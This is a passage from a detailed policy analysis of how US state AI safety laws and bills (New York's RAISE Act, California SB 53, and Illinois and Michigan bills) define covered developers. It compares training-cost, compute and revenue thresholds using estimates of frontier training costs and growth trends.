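The one exception was a company that bought all of a developer's intellectual property rights in a frontier model. It took on the developer's duties and counted as the large developer without having spent anything on training. A small company could have come under the law this way, though it would presumably have known that when it bought the model.

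The objection therefore fails for nearly every startup, and for the same reason the clause did little about distillation by newcomers. Mowshowitz reports that o3-pro's forecast for 2029 had about six American companies training the largest models and about six other companies making distillations above $5 million, with the Canadian developer Cohere listed first in the second group. Few companies in that second group would have been large developers unless they had made many distilled models. The clause mainly affected large developers, which needed a safety protocol to release a smaller version of a frontier model if that version had cost more than $5 million, while a newcomer could release a similar model without one.

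### The governor's condition

In New York, a bill that has passed both houses can wait for months. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that, by tradition, lawmakers don't send the governor a bill until the governor asks for it. The governor can also negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature agrees to pass after the governor signs the bill.

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened either to replace the bill's whole text with California's SB 53 or to veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, then negotiated a compromise that adopted much of the California law but kept several of New York's provisions, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Technology companies had pressed hard for changes, according to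 *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025).

Hochul signed the June text of the act, including the cost test, on December 19, 2025, with a promise that the legislature would replace it.

For the next three months, lawyers had to describe both the signed law and the amended version everyone expected, and some mixed the two. *New York's RAISE Act* (Eden, 2026) combines a $500 million revenue test for developers with the $5 million distillation clause. According to an article in the National Law Review, companies with $500 million in revenue would come under the law if they distilled frontier models. No version of the act had both provisions, since the signed text had no revenue test and the amendment had no distillation clause.

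### What replaced the cost test

Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. It repeals the old article and replaces it with a new one (New York State Senate, 2026). A frontier model is now a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever they cost. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the old definition of cost had left unclear. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

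All frontier developers have to publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only the large ones have to publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risks, and only they face the amendment's civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The next table applies both texts to the runs from the earlier examples. It assumes that the companies operate in New York.

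| Case | Text passed in June 2025 | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| A company with $40 million in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $164 million | All duties | Short report and incident reports |
| The same company does the same run for $86 million | No duties | Short report and incident reports |
| A company with $2 billion in revenue distils its $164 million model for $6.8 million | Duties for both models | Duties for the original only |
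| A startup distils another company's frontier model for $6 million | No duties | No duties |

The amendment thus covers some cheap runs that the cost test would have missed, and falling computing prices no longer raise the limit on operations. But it drops distilled models below 10^26 operations, and it imposes much lighter requirements on developers that spend heavily before they earn much, until their revenue is high enough to meet the revenue test. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that legislators had chosen to measure spending on computing because most AI developers did not yet have significant revenue.

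Hochul's stated reason was that the bill would place broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to her signing memo, quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The changes she listed in the memo were published safety frameworks with standard criteria, reporting of critical incidents and a new office to receive the reports. The legislature's findings at the start of the amendment are about transparency. None of this concerns training costs, distillation or the price of computing.

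More likely, New York dropped the cost test because California's law didn't have one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the new revenue threshold is identical to California's, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that California's law has no distillation clause. The industry group Tech:NYC, in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), welcomed the alignment because it reduced the patchwork of state rules. A company that operates in both states can now use nearly the same definitions in each. Matching California's law is a reasonable goal, but it doesn't show whether $100 million was a good threshold.

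### Eight days in March

The signed act was to take effect on March 19, 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. Hochul signed the amendment eight days later. One section of the amendment took effect immediately and moved the act's starting date to January 1, 2027, the same day the new article replaces the old one.

The cost test seems to have been formally in force between March 19 and March 27. In Digital Policy Alert's database of technology laws, the entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives March 19 as the date the act came into force, and the entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force* treats that date as the start of a grace period. An enforcement action over those eight days is very unlikely, since the legislature had already agreed to repeal the provisions. The cost test will be gone by the time developers have to comply with the RAISE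 Act in January 2027.

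## 2025 to 2026: cost tests and revenue tests in other states

Bills in Illinois, Michigan and California, like New York's, borrowed the $100 million figure from SB 1047, but they had different rules about which models to count and when to price the computing. California and Illinois later enacted laws that use a developer's revenue instead, as New York did.

### Three bills with a $100 million figure

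State Representative Daniel Didech introduced Illinois HB 3506, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, in February 2025. The bill covers anyone who has trained a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) using computing that costs at least $100 million at "prevailing market prices of cloud computing" (Illinois General Assembly, 2025).

Michigan's HB 4668, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), would cover a company that has developed a foundation model with at least $5 million of computing and whose foundation models from the preceding 12 months add up to at least $100 million. Both bills would require a covered developer to publish a safety protocol, report on risks every 90 days and hire an outside auditor every year.

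Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would apply to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations or a "compute cost" above $100 million. It would mainly limit developers' liability.

| | Michigan HB 4668 | Illinois HB 3506 | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar figure | $5 million for one model, and $100 million in total | $100 million for one model | $100 million for one model |
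| Period | Preceding 12 months for the total, no limit for the single model | No limit | No limit |
| Price date | When the developer used the computing | Not stated | Not stated |
| Operations limit | None | None | 10^26, as an alternative to the dollar figure |
| Inflation adjustment | None | None | None |
| Status | Introduced June 24, 2025 | Introduced February 18, 2025 | Proposed |

SB 1047 could not have covered a new model trained with fewer operations than its limit, however expensive computing became. That limit started at 10^26 operations, and a state agency could have changed it later. HB 3506 has no operations limit, so if computing prices rise, it could cover models trained with fewer operations. The next table uses the contract and index prices from the earlier sections. It assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, and that SB 3444's compute cost means rental value.

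| Chip and rent per hour | HB 3506: smallest run covered | SB 3444: smallest run covered | HB 4668: smallest model that costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $3.05 (first half of 2023) | 4.7 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| H100 at $1.73 (December 2025) | 8.2 × 10^25 | 8.2 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| B200 at $2.31 (March 2026) | 1.4 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 7.0 × 10^24 |

The amount of computing needed to reach HB 3506's threshold triples between the first row and the last, and it would fall again if computing returned to its 2023 price. The amount for SB 3444 can fall just as far when computing is expensive, but it can't rise above 10^26 operations.

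### Prices when, and for how long?

HB 3506 doesn't specify the date of the "prevailing" prices it uses. Suppose a developer used 55 million H100-hours to train a model in late 2024, when a one-year contract cost about $2 an hour. The total would be $110 million, above the bill's $100 million threshold. By December 2025 the same hours cost $95 million. If "prevailing" refers to prices at the time of training, the developer stays covered permanently. If it refers to current prices, the developer's duties end although the model hasn't changed, and they return if prices rise enough to put the model back over the threshold. The bill's use of the present tense "costs" slightly favors the second reading, but it would be odd for legislators to have intended that result.

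Michigan's bill avoids this problem by pricing computing when the developer uses it, but the price can still change during a run. A developer might use 10 million H100-hours a month for five months. At a steady rent of $1.90 an hour, the run would cost $95 million. If the rent rose to $2.20 after two months, the run would cost $38 million + $66 million = $104 million, and the developer would pass $100 million only in the last week of training. SB 1047 avoided this uncertainty by using the price at the start of training. The uncertainty matters less under Michigan's bill because its duties apply to a company that has already developed its models.

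The 12-month window lets a company leave. A developer that finishes a $120 million model in March 2026 and then stops training has no duties under the bill after March 2027, even if the model is still in wide use. Under New York's original act, it would have stayed a large developer permanently. (The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes New York's original test as one of annual spending on computing. That fits Michigan's bill better, because New York's total had no time limit.)

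A developer can also fall below a $100 million annual threshold without training any less, if the price of computing drops. Using 60 million H100-hours a year costs $120 million at $2 an hour and $96 million at $1.60.

Michigan's total includes every foundation model. A company that trains twelve models in a year for $9 million each reaches $108 million, even if none comes near 10^26 operations. The $5 million condition excludes only companies whose models all cost less than that. It is also unclear whether experiments count, because the bill refers to a model "developed" with a quantity of computing, which could mean more than the final run. Counting experiments would raise the Chinese developer MiniMax's total for one year from about $32 million to $141 million.

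### When a lower line protects developers

SB 3444 defines "critical harms" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. A developer isn't liable for such harms if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and published a transparency report when it released the model. The bill waives the requirement for both documents if the developer doesn't expect the model to differ materially from one it has already evaluated in a similar way.

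A developer gets the protection only if it publishes the protocol and the report. A developer that publishes neither does not violate the bill, but it can still be sued for ordinary negligence.

Covering more developers therefore makes more of them eligible for immunity. When computing is expensive, the dollar threshold covers some training runs below 10^26 operations, and their developers can claim immunity. When computing gets cheap enough, only runs above 10^26 operations qualify. Someone who wants more developers to publish safety protocols may welcome a low threshold, while someone who wants injured people to be able to sue has reason to prefer a high one.

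A developer near $100 million would have wanted a low cost estimate under SB 1047 or New York's act, but may want a high one under SB 3444 to gain the bill's protection. SB 3444 doesn't define compute cost. A run of 6 × 10^25 operations takes about 42 million H100-hours. At December 2025 prices, that costs $73 million on one-year contracts, which is below the threshold. At SemiAnalysis' composite price it costs $118 million, which is above the threshold, so a developer seeking protection would presumably use that price.

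### How SB 53 lost its cost test

California's SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, began with a cost test. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the version of March 27, 2025 defined a developer as someone who had trained a foundation model with at least $100 million of computing. This definition had little effect because the bill at that stage didn't require anyone to write a safety plan, though it protected employees who reported critical risks and included plans for a public computing cluster.

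On June 17 a working group that Newsom had convened after his veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It sorts thresholds by whether they measure the developer (such as its number of employees), the operations or money used to make the model, the model's abilities (such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities), or the model's impact (such as its number of commercial users). The group's basic advice is to choose a measure that fits the law's purpose. For example, an exemption based on headcount or revenue suits a law meant to spare startups, while ability tests suit a law against misuse.

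The group then asks how early a developer can know the number, how easily it can measure it and whether outsiders can check it. A developer can estimate training compute before it starts. It learns a model's abilities only after training and its impact only after release, when it is too late to impose rules on the training itself. To show why outside checks matter, the group cites an earlier New York law on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them. Many apparently concluded that it did not. A cost test "as reasonably assessed by the developer" creates the same risk.

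The California working group warns against ordinary developer-level thresholds because small companies can build influential and possibly dangerous models, as DeepSeek did, and because a threshold on company size could also cover huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. It also advises against using a cost-level measure alone. Among cost-level measures, it prefers counting computing operations, because dataset size and monetary cost are "difficult to calibrate across different developers". Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reports that compute thresholds may be the "most attractive option" for policymakers, but omits that the group was comparing them only with other cost-level measures. In comments from April 2025, the Institute for Law & AI also preferred compute thresholds combined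 with other measures to developer-level ones, but it expected any fixed number to go out of date.

By July 8 Wiener had turned SB 53 into a transparency law for large developers and dropped the dollar figure. A large developer was now anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that SB 53 differed from both SB 1047 and New York's bill in having no dollar threshold. The working group's remark about monetary cost is the most likely reason for the change. The criticism is also fair, since Gemini Ultra's final run cost $30 million or $191 million depending on the accounting method.

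A week later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, added a second test, which required more than $100 million in annual gross revenue. It cited the working group's doubts about using compute alone and aimed to avoid burdening smaller startups. The group had warned about developer-level tests but had also suggested revenue for that purpose, so the amendment did not simply ignore its warning.

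The committee took the $100 million figure from Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published nine days before the hearing. Anthropic's example thresholds were annual revenue on the order of $100 million, or research or capital spending on the order of $1 billion a year. The committee left out the spending test, which would have covered a well-funded laboratory with few customers.

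In September the revenue figure rose to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among several concessions to the bill's opponents, but gives no calculation for the new figure. The bill now had two tiers. Developers with revenue above $500 million had the fullest duties, and all other developers above 10^26 operations had a short list of duties. The July version would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The new definition could have used monetary resources, which could have brought back a cost test. The September version removed this power and instead had the California Department of Technology make yearly recommendations to the Legislature.

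SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), exactly one year after the veto of SB 1047.

### Illinois adopts the revenue test

Illinois also enacted a law of this kind, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The law combines a computing threshold with the familiar $500 million revenue threshold, which counts the revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year.

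A company that crosses the revenue threshold has more obligations in Illinois than in California. Starting in January 2027, it must have a disclosure statement on file with the state before developing or operating a frontier model there, or pay up to $1,000 a day. Starting in 2028, it must also hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement that California dropped in September 2025 to satisfy opponents.

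### What a fixed revenue figure follows

A revenue test doesn't depend on the price of computing. If H100 rents halve, that doesn't change whether a company has $500 million in sales. Cheaper computing brings more companies above 10^26 operations, but those with little revenue have only the lighter duties. A revenue test spares small companies, as SB 1047's cost test was meant to, without raising the number of operations at which the law starts to apply.

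The $500 million figure shrinks relative to the industry as AI companies sell more. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had revenue of $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 and, by a preliminary count, more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter of 2026. At those rates, the company needed about eight weeks to take in $500 million in 2025 and about four days a year later. The largest developers would have been covered anyway, so growth on this scale matters more for the companies behind them, which can reach $500 million while still far smaller than the leaders. General inflation has the same effect, but much more slowly.

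The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a fast-growing company takes on the full duties late. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue in 2027 and $5 billion in 2028 would stay in the lower tier until January 2029, even though it passed $500 million early in 2028. Anthropic's nearly fifteenfold growth in a year suggests that such a jump is possible. Using the previous year's revenue also lets a company work out on January 1 which tier it is in for the year. That isn't possible under a cost test, because each new training run needs a new estimate.

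### A rich laboratory and a large retailer

The next table applies the tests to four invented developers. The first two train their models on B200s at $2.31 an hour, and none of the four has trained any other models.

| Developer | Michigan HB 4668 | Illinois HB 3506 | Illinois SB 3444 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with $20 million in revenue, one run of 5 × 10^26 operations for $356 million | Covered | Covered | Can claim the shield | Lighter duties |
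| Retailer with $40 billion in revenue, one run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $86 million | Not covered | Not covered | Can claim the shield | All duties |
| Retailer with $40 billion in revenue, ten models for $3 million each | Not covered | Not covered | No shield | Not covered |
| Company with $300 million in revenue, twelve models in a year for $9 million each | Covered | Not covered | No shield | Not covered |

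The laboratory shows the weakness of a revenue test. It spends four times as much on its run as the retailer in the second row and trains a much larger model, yet it doesn't have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Its public report can be limited to facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. It must still report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Under Anthropic's spending alternative, the laboratory would have had to publish a plan if it spent around $1 billion a year on research. It may also have to publish one once it starts selling its model, but a model can be dangerous before it earns any revenue.

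The retailer looks like the working group's other worry, a big company with a small AI business. SB 53 counts all of its revenue, including grocery sales. The operations limit mostly solves this problem, because a retailer that trains ten modest models is exempt however much it sells. One that trains a model above 10^26 operations is doing far more than experimenting with AI, and can easily afford to write a safety plan. DeepSeek was the group's example of a small developer that a size test would miss. Its V3 model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the limit, so SB 53 would not have covered it at any level of revenue.

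A developer's ownership can matter more than its own sales. The final text of SB 53, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. A company therefore can't avoid the revenue test by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. But two startups with identical models and $5 million each in revenue fall into different tiers if a large corporation controls one and holds only a minority stake in the other.

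The Future of Privacy Forum judged that New York's original spending test would have captured a different and "potentially broader" set of companies than the revenue test. The first two rows suggest that the set would be different but not necessarily broader, because a cost test covers the laboratory but not the retailer, while SB 53's full duties apply to the retailer but not the laboratory.

### Where training cost remains

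None of the laws that California, New York and Illinois settled on includes a training-cost test. Only California's will be in effect in December 2026, because the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. New York's original cost test formally remains in statute until then.

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would count actual spending on AI, while other federal proposals build on state laws. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a plan that OpenAI published in June 2026 for "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. If Congress did that with the three enacted laws, the federal law would probably include the revenue test.

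In the European Union, Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the estimated cost of training among the criteria that the regulator may consider besides the limit of 10^25 operations. Others include a model's number of parameters, the size of its dataset, its energy use and its number of users. According to the California working group, the annex sets no amount of money for the cost criterion, so falling prices can't make it outdated. However, a developer also can't use the criterion to work out in advance whether its model qualifies.

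The cost criterion probably adds little to the operations limit. At the December 2025 contract price, 10^25 operations on H100s cost about $12 million in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. On B200s at the March 2026 price, they cost about $7 million. The operations limit already covers an ordinary run that costs more than this. The cost criterion could matter mainly where a developer paid a great deal for relatively few operations, as can happen in reinforcement learning.

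## 2023 to 2026: the $100 million line against the largest training runs

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the computing for its final training run would have cost about $78 million to rent. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train. GPT-4 would have fallen just below a $100 million line, while Grok 4 cost about five times that amount. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, but the number of operations in the largest runs has grown faster. Even so, several of the best models of those years cost less than $100 million to train.

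### Estimates for the leading models

Most of the operation counts in the next table come from a list of models above 10^25 operations that Epoch AI compiled in 2025. Epoch AI grades its estimates as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. Anthropic supplied the costs of its two Sonnet models. An asterisk marks a cost calculated from operations or GPU-hours, usually assuming $2 per H100-hour, 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization.

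| Model | Release | Operations | Cost of the final run | Basis and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $78 million | Hardware and training time, low-precision |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | $191 million | Hardware details and benchmark scores, low-precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Tens of millions | Benchmark scores, low-precision; company statement on cost |
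| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $62 million* | Published size, data and GPU-hours, high-precision |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | $450–650 million* | Hardware, training time and xAI's statements, high-precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 (1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26) | Tens of millions | Operations worked out from the company's statement on cost |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 or 2.6 × 10^26* | $90 million* or $390 million* | Two methods that disagree |
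| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 (5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26) | $70–280 million* | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | $490 million | xAI's statements, often vague |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably fewer than GPT-4.5 | No figure | Epoch AI's inference |
| Closed models of 2026 | 2026 | No credible estimate | No credible estimate | – |

(The lower figure for Grok 3 uses Grok 4's cost per operation.)

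When a developer publishes nothing, Epoch AI often estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known training compute and finds the amount of compute that matches the model's score. It then takes the median over all the benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch left out each known model in turn and estimated its compute as if it were unknown. The estimates missed by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations, when the true number was 1.0 × 10^24.

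An error of that size can move a model across the $100 million line. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, apparently based on benchmark scores, which would cost about $90 million. Epoch AI's study of OpenAI's budget used the size of the cluster, the length of the run and a rent of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The geometric midpoints of its ranges give about 185 million GPU-hours, $390 million and 2.6 × 10^26 operations. Combining all the low values gives $130 million, and all the high values $1.2 billion. The estimate of the cluster's size draws on satellite images of the data center, which seem like better evidence than a benchmark curve, so GPT-4.5 was probably well over the line.

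For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimated 246 million H100-hours by scaling up what it knew about Grok 3. It then priced the run in two ways. Renting the chips at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour gives $490 million. Adding the chips' loss of value during the run to the cost of electricity gives the same figure. Electricity accounts for only $25–62 million of that, based on 310 gigawatt-hours at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Both methods rely on the same guess at the hours, so their agreement doesn't confirm that guess. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, those hours yield only 3.5 × 10^26 operations. Reaching 5 × 10^26 would take about 57% utilization, or some 8-bit arithmetic.

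Outsiders can only guess how much computing went into training the closed models of 2026. The LessWrong post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* supposes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 uses 1.3 trillion parameters for each token. Even if that is right, nobody outside the company knows how many tokens it was trained on. The usual formula gives 1.6 × 10^26 operations for 20 trillion training tokens and 7.8 × 10^26 for 100 trillion.

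### How quickly the largest runs pull away

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose the largest run grows by a factor g each year in operations, and a dollar buys h times as many operations each year. Spending on the largest run then grows by g / h. After t years from a common start,

operations limit / largest run = 1 / g^t

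dollar line / largest run = (h / g)^t

From 2023 to 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.45 times as much computing each year. With h = 1.45 and g = 5, spending grows about 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's own figure for the growth of training costs is 3.5-fold. The last column of the next table uses the slower 2.4-fold growth that Cottier and colleagues found.

| Years | Fixed operations limit, as a share of the largest run | Fixed dollar line, spending up 3.4-fold a year | Fixed dollar line, spending up 2.4-fold a year |
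|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 1/3.4 | 1/2.4 |
| 2 | 1/25 | 1/12 | 1/5.8 |
| 3 | 1/125 | 1/41 | 1/14 |

A fixed dollar line therefore also falls behind the largest runs, but more slowly than a fixed operations limit. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, cheaper computing offsets log 1.45 / log 5, or 23%, of the growth in the largest runs. Developers' rising budgets account for the rest of the growth. Adjusting the line for inflation would barely help. After three years, it would be 1/38 of the cost of the largest runs instead of 1/41.

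The uncertainty in the growth rate matters more. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth in operations is fourfold to sixfold a year, which would put the dollar line between 1/21 and 1/71 of the largest run after three years.

Estimates of annual spending growth differ, at 3.4-fold and 2.4-fold, partly because they cover different years and models. The lower rate is for the largest models of any kind up to 2023. The higher rate comes from dividing the fivefold annual growth in operations for the top five language models since 2020 by the annual improvement in operations per dollar from better chips. This assumes that only better chips made operations cheaper, which was probably false over the earlier period. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If spending grew only 2.4-fold, each dollar bought 1.7 to 2.1 times as many operations every year,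 well above the hardware trend. Shorter number formats and Google's cheap in-house chips probably explain part of the difference.

Other measures of spending don't settle the matter. According to Epoch AI, the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers has risen 1.9-fold a year, but that figure doesn't account for how long a developer uses each machine. Epoch AI attributes only 40% to 48% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips. Company spending on computing has grown faster than hardware costs, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though much of that money may go to running models for customers.

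Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, the record-holders at either end of a 28-month span, training operations grew 24-fold (3.9-fold a year) and their rental value grew 6.3-fold (2.2-fold a year). A limit of 10^26 operations was almost five times GPT-4's run, and a limit of $100 million was 1.3 times its rental value, but both were only a fifth of the corresponding figures for Grok 4. By this comparison, cheaper computing offset about 42% of the growth in operations, more than the trend suggests, but the comparison rests on two rough estimates.

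The known record has not changed since then. With fivefold growth each year, somebody would have passed 10^27 operations around the end of 2025. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), asks whether anyone will do so before June 2027. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's cost estimates, in *The price of the frontier*, still had the most expensive known run at roughly ten times GPT-4's cost in July 2026. It seems more likely that developers stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate the largest runs than that those runs stopped growing for a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and a run of Grok 4's cost would have taken about 5% of that.

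### Leading models below $100 million

The best model doesn't always come from the largest training run. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "a mid-sized model that cost a few $10M's to train". He adds that, contrary to rumors, its training did not involve a larger or more expensive model. Whether it did matters under a law like New York's original act, which would have covered a cheap model distilled from an expensive one.

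Amodei doesn't explain what he counts or how he values Anthropic's computing. He was also arguing that DeepSeek's low costs were not unusual, and a low figure for his own company's model helped that argument. Still, the figure is plausible, since the 3.6 × 10^25 operations Epoch AI estimates would cost about $50 million at $2 per H100-hour.

In February 2025 Anthropic told the newsletter One Useful Thing that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and would not count as a 10^26 model, though its future models would be much bigger. Epoch AI derived its figure for the model from that statement, so the figure can't confirm the cost.

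These two models were typical. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Three times GPT-4's compute is 6.3 × 10^25 operations, or about $88 million at $2 per H100-hour. So a $100 million threshold could have covered Grok 3 and Grok 4 but missed most of the period's leading models. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed those models too. Some of them may still have cost more than $100 million because of long reinforcement learning stages, which cost more per operation.

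GPT-5 is the clearest case of a new flagship model whose final training run was smaller than its predecessor's. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training. From around September 2024, they got much more out of reinforcement learning by training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that this let them cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 takes $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, while the new methods produce an equally good model with $20 million and $2 million.

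The tenfold saving is approximate and depends on the benchmark, and the dollar amounts are not estimates of GPT-5's actual cost. GPT-5 could have cost less than GPT-4.5 but still more than $100 million. The illustration does show, however, how a model's training cost could drop from twice the legal threshold to less than a quarter of it in one step, even if the price of computing did not fall.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have the time, the computing for experiments or enough good post-training data to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and was under pressure from competitors. It therefore saw the dip as temporary and expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. No one has yet published an estimate that could be used to test that forecast. Amodei also expects companies to put savings into larger runs. He argues that if a new method halves the cost of a given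 ability, companies spend as much as before or more, because a smarter model is worth so much to them.

### What better methods add below the line

Better training methods, or algorithmic progress, make the models that a cost test exempts more capable even in years when chip prices don't move.

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, estimates that the operations needed for a given performance halve every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. Amodei recalls that his team's 2020 paper found a yearly gain of 1.68-fold, and guesses that the rate was about fourfold by early 2025. His guess may include cheaper computing, since he mentions hardware just before giving it. If the tenfold saving from reasoning came on top of ordinary progress at CNAS's rate, the total gain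 that year was about 27-fold.

Multiplying these rates by the hardware drift of 1.45 shows how quickly a fixed $100 million buys more ability, measured in the operations that the original methods would have needed:

| Assumption about better methods | Growth in a year, including hardware | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold a year | 3.9 times | 60 times |
| Fourfold a year, already including hardware | 4 times | 64 times |
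| Fourfold a year, with hardware extra | 5.8 times | 195 times |
| 2.7-fold for two years and 27-fold for one | 3.9 or 39 times | 600 times |

Better chips alone would give a factor of three, so most of what becomes possible below the $100 million line comes from better methods. A fixed limit on operations allows the same gains from those methods.

In March 2026, $100 million of B200 rental bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, 6.7 times what GPT-4 used. After three years of training methods improving 2.7-fold a year, each operation achieved as much as about 20 of GPT-4's. An exempt developer could thus train a model that would have needed about 130 times GPT-4's computing with 2023 methods. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI historically raised training compute about a hundredfold from one whole-numbered GPT to the next.

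The calculation assumes that an exempt developer knows the current methods. CNAS points out that leading companies have begun to keep theirs secret, which would slow other developers down. DeepSeek's results suggest that a capable outsider can still find or rediscover many methods.

### Checking two forecasts from 2024

CNAS projected future training costs and computing from an estimate that GPT-4 had cost $50 million. Its figures are for the final training run, in 2022 dollars. Some of them can now be compared with later evidence.

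| Forecast by CNAS | Year | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A run of 10^26 operations costs $155 million | 2024 | $165 million on H100s under contract, second quarter |
| The same run costs about $80 million (from CNAS's hardware trend) | 2026 | $71 million on B200s, March |
| The largest run uses 2.3 × 10^26 operations and costs $280 million | 2024 | GPT-4.5, probably trained that year: about 2.6 × 10^26 and $390 million |
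| The largest run costs about $650 million | 2025 | Grok 4: $490 million |
| The largest run costs $1.5 billion | 2026 | No credible estimate |
| A model as good as GPT-4 costs $4 million | 2024 | DeepSeek-V3: $5.6 million, and probably better than GPT-4 |
| A model as good as a 10^26 model of 2024 costs about $10 million | 2026 | No direct measurement |

This is a good record for a projection made by extending straight lines. The last row matters most for a cost test and is the hardest to check. Epoch AI's illustration of matching GPT-4.5 for $22 million in 2025 is of the right order of magnitude, but no one has published such a run. CNAS expects the same ability to cost less than $1 million by 2028. It projects that the cost of any given ability will fall about a thousandfold in five years, provided that better chips and methods remain available.

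*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a federal agency that would approve large models before release, uses the CNAS projection, so the two documents amount to one forecast. The proposal puts the cost of threshold-level ability at over $150 million at the time, $1 million by 2028 and under $100,000 before 2030. CNAS had projected these falls on the condition that its trends continued, but the proposal leaves out that condition.

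The proposal also wrongly concludes from it that a regulator who left the limit at 10^26 operations would end up regulating anybody with a few chips. The $100,000 model would be cheap mainly because it would use far fewer operations, about 2.6 × 10^23 on CNAS's assumptions, so it would fall below the limit. A run that used 10^26 operations would still cost around $30 million in 2029, according to CNAS.

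*Certified Safe* does identify a real dilemma, though, the one Dean Ball described. Cheaper computing gives a regulator reason to raise an operations limit, but better methods give it reason to lower the limit.

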